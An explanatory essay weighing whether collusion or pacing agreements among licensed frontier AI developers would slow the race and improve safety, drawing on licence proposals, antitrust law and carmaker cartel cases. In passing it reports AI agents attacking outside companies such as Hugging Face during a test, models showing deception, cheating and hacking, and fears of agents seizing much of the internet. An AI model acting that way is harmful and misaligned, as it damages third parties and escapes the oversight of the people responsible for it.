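# Whether collusion among licensed frontier AI developers would slow the race and improve safety

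## What collusion among licensed AI developers would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and their competitors include Meta and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Some researchers and politicians think these systems are dangerous enough that a company should need a licence before it builds or sells one.

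If only a few companies held licences, they might stop competing hard with one another. Economists usually count that as a harm, because customers pay more and get less. In AI it might also have a benefit, since many people who worry about the technology blame competition for how hastily companies develop it. No government has yet licensed a closed group of frontier developers, so the evidence on how such a group would behave is mostly indirect.

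### What a licence would permit and require

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licence design, modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. The scheme covers any model that a company plans to train with computing power above a high threshold. Before training, the company needs an authorisation covering the model's details, a training timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements for lawful deployment, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them. After training, the experiments are run and the results are checked. A model that passes receives a deployment card with the conditions of lawful use and instructions for safety measures that continue after release. Each approval covers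 one model, so a "licensed developer" under this design is a company that repeatedly wins approvals.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes one way companies in several countries could work under the same conditions. Each government would first require companies to give notice of large training runs, then to provide a risk assessment, and eventually to get its approval before starting a run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants, would write shared standards and monitor compliance. Restricting access to chips would help enforce the system. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the advanced chips needed for frontier training, and under a further treaty, a country without a certified regulatory regime could not import them.

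Neither design sets a maximum number of licensees. A newcomer that could pay for the training run and pass the tests would be approved, and Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. The bigger obstacle is the training run, which he expects to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, out of reach for any start-up or university. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends towards one or a few producers even without licensing. Training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. Skilled staff, data and chips are also scarce.

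A licence would add a legal barrier to these economic ones, because even a rich newcomer with enough chips would need a regulator's permission to use them. The group would be fully closed only if a government capped the number of licences or set terms that only the existing companies could meet. The licence would also be required only above the compute threshold. Anyone could build models below it, and Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition there.

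### What exists in 2026

No international licence for frontier AI exists. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were still calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. In November, the British parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified gaps in Britain that include the lack of statutory access to models, safety evidence before release and a power to stop a dangerous system.

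The United States has something closer to a licence, though officially it has none. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also does not define its key term, "covered frontier model", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this gap as a matter for Congress.

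Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July it reportedly got the administration's clearance for a wide launch.

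Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president control when a company may release a model and who sees it first. This seems a fair description of the controls on release. But Conner describes no limit on who may train a frontier model, and the administration has kept the framework secret, so a newcomer cannot find out what requirements it would have to meet. This is far from a closed group of licensees with known terms.

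### Collusion, and what it is not

Collusion means rivals restraining competition together, by explicit agreement or by tacit understanding. In a cartel, the explicit form, rivals agree on prices, output, customers or entry. Companies can also collude tacitly without meeting, when each keeps its price up or holds back its next model because it expects the others to do the same for as long as it does.

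American law treats the two forms differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's basic law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering whether they did any good. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. Tacit coordination with no agreement behind it does not violate Section 1.

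A merger puts companies under one owner and ends all rivalry between them. Colluding companies stay separate and keep their own profits, and each could gain by secretly breaking the deal. Belfield proposes a single public-private project for frontier training for the United States and its allies, which would be closer to a merger than to a cartel.

Companies can also cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both remained free to set their own prices and release dates. A joint safety standard, which sets a test that everyone must pass, is the same kind of cooperation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes another example, the voluntary accord on internal and external reviews that AI executives signed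 at the White House in September 2026. A joint standard becomes collusion only if the companies use it to delay one another's products or to keep newcomers out.

A pacing agreement is harder to place. It limits how fast AI capabilities advance, and it need not touch prices. Felstead examines a scheme of this kind that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the safeguards are good enough. The legal position depends on how the companies come to stop:

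- If each stops by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If they sign a contract to stop, a court may well treat it as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it outright.
- If each signs separately with the same outside auditor, the effect may be much the same, though Felstead thinks the companies would have a better argument for a court to weigh the benefits.
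- If a law requires them to stop, they break no antitrust rule by obeying it.

By the definition above, a pacing agreement that companies make among themselves is collusion on speed instead of price. An antitrust lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown.

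Governments can achieve a similar result by mandate. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. This is a common rule, meaning one limit on development speed that binds every developer, whoever sets it. A pacing agreement could set the same limit if every developer joined. But when governments set the limit, companies don't need to meet and bargain over it, so they have no occasion to agree on prices as well.

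### Five things licensees could agree on

An agreement among licensees could cover any of five matters, alone or together.

| Object of agreement | What the licensees might settle | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A minimum charge for subscriptions or use | Customers pay more; licensees earn more on each sale |
| Customer access | Who serves which customers or countries, or whom nobody serves | Customers lose choice, and some lose the service |
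| Speed of capability progress | A cap on training compute, or a minimum gap between models | The licensees' stronger systems arrive later |
| Safety effort | A minimum for testing and safety research, or a ceiling on it | A minimum raises the effort of the laggards; a ceiling lowers that of the leaders |
| Treatment of entrants | Joint lobbying for stricter licence terms, or a shared refusal to supply newcomers | Fewer new licensees; less pressure on the existing ones |

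Collusion could raise or lower safety effort, meaning the compute, staff and time that a company uses to make its systems less likely to cause harm. Licensees might agree to test every model for three months. They might equally agree that nobody will test for longer than three weeks, so that none of them looks careless beside the others.

Agreements on price and customers do not directly slow AI development. By restricting competition, they let licensees earn rent, which is profit above what a company needs to stay in the business. A company can spend its rent on safety research, on developing AI faster or on its shareholders. Good intentions would not protect such an agreement in an American court. Felstead gives the example of companies that agree not to undercut one another so that they can all afford safety research, and he warns that a court could still treat this as price fixing.

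### Why a licence makes collusion easier

Rivals that want to collude must agree on terms, notice when someone breaks them, and stop newcomers from undermining the agreement. General economic reasoning suggests that licensing would help with all three, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

Belfield thinks that international governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies. That group is small enough to negotiate a price or a schedule together, and each company could use a register of licences to see whose consent it needs. Restricting entry also protects their agreement. High prices normally attract a new seller who charges less, but if that seller must first obtain a licence, the existing companies can keep charging high prices while it waits, or permanently if the licence never comes.

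Regulation also brings competitors together, because officials consult them and standards bodies put them on the same committees. The AI companies already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum exists to promote safety, and its members have an arrangement for sharing information. Felstead sees value in such exchanges but counts the sharing of commercially sensitive information among the antitrust risks.

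The data that licensees must report may matter most, at least for an agreement on speed. A rival's progress on an unreleased model is much harder to see than its prices, and a company that cannot see that progress has little reason to trust a promise to go slowly. Under the design in *Certified Safe*, every developer would give the regulator a training timeline and a forecast of its model's capabilities. Belfield imagines national safety institutes telling one another the date a named company intends to start training. With records like these, each licensee could check whether the others were keeping to a slower schedule.

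The records would go to officials, not to competitors. *Certified Safe* recommends strict information security at the regulator, partly to protect competition, and the routine data-centre reports that Belfield proposes would be anonymous. Reported data would therefore help colluders only if it leaked or the government published it. A regulator that watches a handful of companies closely is also well placed to notice a price cartel. It would find a tacit understanding harder to detect, because that leaves no contract or minutes.

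### Racing, and two opposite predictions

Developers are racing when fear of losing to a rival leads them to develop faster, or with less safety work, than they would jointly choose. Felstead calls the danger a "race to the bottom" and quotes earlier research that describes it as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes that it gains by defecting.

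The definition has two parts, speed and reduced safety effort, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a licensee plans to release a model in twelve months, with the last three for testing, and then learns that a rival will be ready in ten. It could hire more engineers, finish training two months sooner and keep the full three months of testing. The model would then come out earlier with no less safety work on it, although the world would have less time to prepare. Or the licensee could keep its original date and move compute from safety research into training, which would produce a stronger model with less safety work behind it. An agreement on release dates would prevent the first response but not the second.

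The definition also measures racing only against the pace that the developers would choose together. The public bears much of the risk and might want a slower pace, so collusion could end racing in this sense and still leave development too fast.

Vipra and Korinek see reasons for concentration to help safety and reasons for it to do harm, and people disagree about collusion for similar reasons. One view is that licensees who collude no longer fear losing to a rival, so they take more time over each model and can fund more safety work from their rents. The opposing view is that without the risk of losing customers to a more careful rival, licensees do less safety work, charge more and keep the money. On this view, their high prices then attract developers bound by neither the licence nor the agreement, such as foreign companies or groups that publish their models for anyone to run, and the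 race restarts at a pace the licensees no longer control.

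## The case that less rivalry would make AI safer

People who think that less rivalry would make AI safer can draw on five claims:

1. Each developer fears that it will lose its lead if it slows down alone.
2. An agreement that also binds its rivals would remove this fear.
3. Developers could use the extra time to make their systems safer.
4. Secure profits would let them pay for that work and hold back risky models.
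5. A few developers are easier to watch than many.

Leaders of AI companies have publicly made the claims about fear, agreement and time. Few people defend the claim about profits, although the case for having licensees fix prices for the sake of safety depends on it.

### Why developers fear slowing down alone

In most industries, a company that sells unsafe products loses customers, faces lawsuits or attracts regulation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that these incentives seem weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay less for a riskier one, and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Safety work also takes money and time, and delay hurts a company most when being first brings a large reward. The first company can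 win customers who are reluctant to switch and can secure scarce staff, data and hardware.

This creates the collective action problem behind racing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that companies want a level of risk close to what is best for society, which Askell and colleagues believed was true of many. The second is that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Later entrants sometimes do better because they can build on the leader's research, and in those cases companies have less reason to cut corners.

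AI development may also have no finishing line. Developers would then keep hurrying to stay ahead, and those with rivals close behind would have more reason to trade safety for speed than a company far in front. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that described the same pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for preventing any one company from slowing down alone. They know their employers well, but competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not slow down.

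### What the companies ask for

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, possibly faster than people can understand or control.

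On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace now. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

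- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

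Pacing, as Amodei described it, means companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He stressed that it does not mean halting training.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but wrote that the details needed working through. None of the replies included a number or a date, and Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

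There was also reason to doubt how much oversight the developers would accept. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Parekh summarises as follows. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement. A company could not train or deploy a more capable model without matching gains in safety.

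The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

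None of the three steps or five principles concerns prices or dividing customers. The September plan left room for a pacing agreement with government support. By November, Amodei was asking for a common rule set by law, which is very different from asking for a cartel. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the new law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

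### How an agreement would remove the fear

Suppose every frontier company had to wait 60 days before using its newest model to help build the next. A company that waited wouldn't fall behind its rivals, because they would be waiting too. But one of them might cheat and get 60 days of AI-assisted research that the others had given up.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely. Companies need to trust one another. They should gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose a lot if nobody does. A company should lose little if it cooperates and the others don't, and it should gain little by cheating. A short waiting period helps with the last two conditions, since a company can lose or gain at most 60 days each time. Outside evaluators working inside every company help with trust, because they can see what the newest model is doing and report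 a breach while there is still time to respond.

Anthropic had raised a similar idea in June, suggesting a coordinated slowdown or pause. Scientific American reports that Anthropic thought the leading labs would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

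The agreement would remove a company's fear only of rivals that had also joined. Amodei accepts that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their companies' lead over China's, Chinese projects would overtake them. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If he is right, American companies could not get the time he wants by agreeing among themselves. They would need China to join, or stricter export controls to lengthen the lead, and Amodei wants both. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

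Antitrust law might also prevent an agreement among American companies, as Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

### What developers would do with the time

In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought there was little to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show deception, cheating and unwanted hacking, and researchers can study how those behaviours arise and test ways to prevent them. Extra time would also give the public longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

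A waiting period gives safety research an advantage that a general slowdown would not. Anthropic announced on 30 November that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on greater capabilities. Parekh notes that it can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Safety researchers therefore get two weeks with the model before capability researchers can use it to build a stronger one.

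Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is good evidence that delay can lead to more safety effort when managers want it to. It is weaker evidence that the models themselves become safer, since the number of security issues doesn't show how serious they were or whether the next model will behave as intended.

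Critics disagree about whether the extra time would be worth having. Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to one that nobody could control, the waits would delay the disaster by a total of 84 days. Decker objects in *Three Points on AI Safety* (2026) that a pause would come too early and might never end. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and he thinks people will never know for certain that they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. That is a strong argument against stopping until the problem is solved, but it doesn't apply to a wait of fixed length.

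### Whether secure profits would help

Suppose a licensee finishes a model and finds signs that it could help people build weapons. Fixing the problem would take six months. In a competitive market, some of its customers would meanwhile move to a rival's newer model and might never return. If the licensees had agreed not to take one another's customers, the company would keep them. It would still lose six months of extra sales from the new model, but the high prices it charged for its older models could pay for the repairs. Delay would be much cheaper, so managers could more easily choose to fix the model before releasing it.

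This is the best case for letting licensees collude on price or customers, and few people make it openly. The company heads who want a slower pace do not argue for it in their public proposals. Decker comes closest. He argues that AI companies can reduce the danger by taking costly steps, such as closer monitoring during training or delay when something looks risky. To afford them, he writes, they need a lead over the trailing companies and "some degree of market power". (A company called Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

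Decker does not call for a cartel, and his argument does not directly support one. A company can gain market power by making a better product. Collusion could add to its profits, but it would not put its models further ahead of those from companies outside the agreement.

Some indirect evidence suggests that financial pressure makes companies less careful. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. But investors could also demand a cartel's extra profits, and a company can stay private without colluding. Most of the evidence on whether companies spend protected profits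 on safety comes from other industries.

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends partly on competition. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar influence. Licensees that agreed not to compete for staff or customers would weaken this pressure. His position makes most sense if rivals slow down together but keep competing on safety. Mowshowitz doubts even this, because Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, which encourages other companies to race too.

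### Whether a few developers are easier to watch

Pacing advocates' proposals imply that there should be fewer developers so that governments can watch them better, though the advocates rarely say so. If every frontier company needs a team of evaluators with the same access as an employee, fifty companies need ten times as many teams as five. A waiting period also works only if someone can check every company that might break it, which is easier when there are few.

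This supports keeping the number of frontier developers small but is a weak argument for protecting the existing ones. High costs already limit the number, and Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A newcomer that reached the frontier could admit evaluators like the other companies. Evaluators could also monitor the companies while they continued to compete with each other.

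### Why the companies do not simply slow down

If the heads of the AI companies believe in a slower pace, they could slow down on their own. The evening Amodei published his essay in September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. He wrote that failing to would show the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit.

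The usual reply is that a company that slows alone gives ground to less cautious rivals, so the world gets equally powerful AI from people who take less care. Decker adds that if all the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. If both fail, Alexander wants to preserve the option of those companies racing ahead and using their lead to improve safety. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) objects that this last option amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build the dangerous technology first.

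AI companies sometimes delay their work despite competitive pressure. OpenAI paused some of its development after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has postponed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models, without an agreement or secure profits. The pressure seems to limit how long a company will wait. Anthropic accepts a 14-day delay when acting alone but recommends that everyone wait at least 60 days.

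*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan that the usual objection does not address. One company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if the others do not stop too. It would lose some time but need not lose its place permanently. Irving also questions whether companies are easier to persuade if they only have to promise to pause once others do. A company bound by such a promise must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

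Some critics think the reply fails even if it is right about competition. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September on similar grounds, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

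Each developer can justify continuing to develop frontier AI by saying that its rivals would do worse, but they cannot all be right. With an agreement to slow down, they would not have to settle which of them is right, provided that the companies most willing to take risks also signed it.

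## The case that protected developers would neglect safety and overcharge

Critics of such an agreement can accept that competition makes developers hurry. They object that competition also punishes carelessness, and that licensees who stopped competing would no longer face that punishment. They expect licensees to do less safety work, charge higher prices, and shut out newcomers in the name of safety.

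### A company with nobody to lose customers to

In *Annual Survey of Economic Theory* (1935), the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He pointed out that running a business at its best takes trouble, and he suspected that many monopolists, protected from rivals, would rather give up some profit than take that trouble. Economists usually assumed that a monopolist finds the most profitable price and charges it.

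Safety work is troublesome because somebody has to look for faults that no customer has complained about, and then hold back a product that colleagues want to sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that three more months of testing would cost a licensee $300 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. If a failure would drive away customers worth $10 billion in profit, the testing saves $500 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the licensees have agreed not to take one another's customers, a failure might cost only $1 billion. The same testing would then save $50 million on average, and a manager who cares only about profit would skip it.

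The licence itself could restore some of the lost incentive, because a failure could lose the company a valuable asset. If the licence is worth $40 billion and a failure carries a one-in-five chance of losing it, testing saves an expected further $400 million, which is enough to make it worthwhile again. If the chance is only one in ten, the extra saving is too small. Critics can reasonably doubt that a government would revoke the licence of one of only four or five companies when banks, hospitals and its own army depend on them.

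Customers also leave only if they notice a failure and care about it. Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge the safety of a complex model, and few people would cancel a subscription over a risk to strangers. Competition gives little protection against risks to strangers, so there is less protection for collusion to remove. A manager who wants a quiet life may put off building stronger models as well as testing them, which would give supporters of a slowdown part of what they want.

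The evidence that colluding companies overcharge is much stronger. *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor, 2014) collected more than 2,000 estimates of how much cartels had raised prices, and the median was 23%. *How Much Do Cartels Overcharge?* (Boyer and Kotchoni, 2015) corrected the estimates for bias and arrived at about 16%, which would add roughly $3 to a $20 monthly subscription. If the law protected licensees from new competitors, they could probably charge more than an ordinary cartel, and they would have no obligation to spend the extra revenue on safety.

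### Agreeing not to outdo one another

Licensees can also neglect safety deliberately, by agreeing not to outdo one another. When one publishes a more thorough test, its rivals look careless until they match it, and a regulator may demand it of everyone. They all save money if nobody goes first. US and European authorities have accused carmakers of this kind of agreement over exhaust fumes. As with AI risk, much of the harm from exhaust fumes falls on people who never bought the product.

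In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for allegedly conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*). The companies had publicly described their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls free of charge. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would announce or install a device before the others.

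The government's first example was a device that returned leaking gases to the engine to be burned. The companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but the group agreed to try to hold it back until 1963. The second example was exhaust controls, which the industry told California not to expect before the 1967 models. State law made such controls compulsory about a year after officials had approved two devices. In June 1964 the officials approved four, all from independent manufacturers. The carmakers then said they could fit their own equipment to the 1966 models.

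These allegations never went to trial. In October 1969 a judge approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing, but had to stop making such agreements and license the patents to anyone for free.

Car buyers in the 1950s were unlikely to pay much extra for cleaner air in Los Angeles. The pressure on carmakers came from the state, which could demand only what somebody had shown to be possible. By acting together, the carmakers controlled what the state knew was possible. An AI regulator would depend on its licensees in a similar way. If all five said that a certain test would not be ready until next year, the regulator would have trouble finding anyone to contradict them. In California, independent manufacturers contradicted the carmakers, and outside evaluators might do the same for AI if they had enough access to the models.

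The comparison is weaker for a pacing agreement. The carmakers delayed safety equipment while they went on selling cars, whereas AI developers who slowed down would be delaying the dangerous product itself and giving up revenue. The American case is therefore a reason to worry about what else the companies might agree on once they were meeting to discuss the pace, but not a reason to think that a slower pace would make AI less safe.

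The European case is better established, because the companies admitted their part in it. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The cars used a urea solution called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A bigger tank of AdBlue allows more thorough cleaning or a longer drive between refills, but it takes up room. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean better than the law required, although the Commission found that they all had the technology to do so.

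The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission cut the fines by a fifth because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any agreement on prices or customers.

Critics fear something similar from licensed AI companies. A licence sets a legal minimum of safety work. If the licensees agree not to exceed it, the minimum also becomes the maximum, without any company breaching its licence. They would also be harder to catch than the carmakers. Anyone with the right instrument can measure nitrogen oxides, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so an outsider might never notice that five companies had all stopped testing at the same point.

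The Commission also told the carmakers that it had been lawful to standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss the quality of the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it. By the same reasoning, AI developers could share test methods as long as each remained free to test more than the others. The European decision is therefore a poor argument against all joint safety work. Two cases from one industry also cannot show how often companies that cooperate on safety end up holding it back.

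### Whether AI developers compete on safety now

A ceiling on safety effort would do the most harm if developers were already competing on safety. But the rivalry that people notice is mostly over how capable the models are. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), his evidence was that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark.

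Customers have most reason to care about faults that hurt them. A business that wants an agent to do its accounts will avoid one that cheats on the task, but it has much less reason to ask whether the same model might one day escape its developer's control. If developers compete on safety, they probably compete hardest on faults like cheating, so collusion would threaten that part of their safety work most. For catastrophic risks, competition for recruits and reputation is more likely to matter than competition for customers, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". His account is some evidence that this competition exists, though he is not a neutral source.

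### Safety as a reason to keep others out

The most common charge against the AI companies is that they talk about danger to protect themselves from competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen made it in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted some heads of AI companies among the bootleggers. He wrote that they would make more money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not challenge. He cited American banking as a precedent, because he thinks the reforms after the 2008 crisis left the biggest banks bigger. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has a commercial interest too.

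Others have since applied the charge to Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller compared Amodei's proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026), Kahn countered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

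The charge became more serious in September, when Amodei's essay asked for permission to coordinate as well as for rules. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Three days after the essay, he said it alarmed him when companies asked for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away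 from a company's profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Ferguson was right to look at the two requests together, because companies that obtained both would have everything a cartel needs. Rules that keep newcomers out are a nuisance to customers, but the licensed companies may still compete with each other. Permission to coordinate does limited damage if a newcomer can undercut the group.

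It is less clear that the companies asked for both. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Law360 describes approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. By President Trump's account, the rules would harm the companies more than shield them from competitors. He has wondered why they would want rules that, if strongly enforced, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

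Amodei answered in a post on X to the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cites SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Anthropic supported. It has a threshold of $500 million, and he says companies below it are completely exempt. He adds that the testing Anthropic has recommended to the government is stricter for frontier models than for others, and that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hold back only the very best models while the rest caught up. He writes that all this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps their challengers, including those that publish their models for anyone to run.

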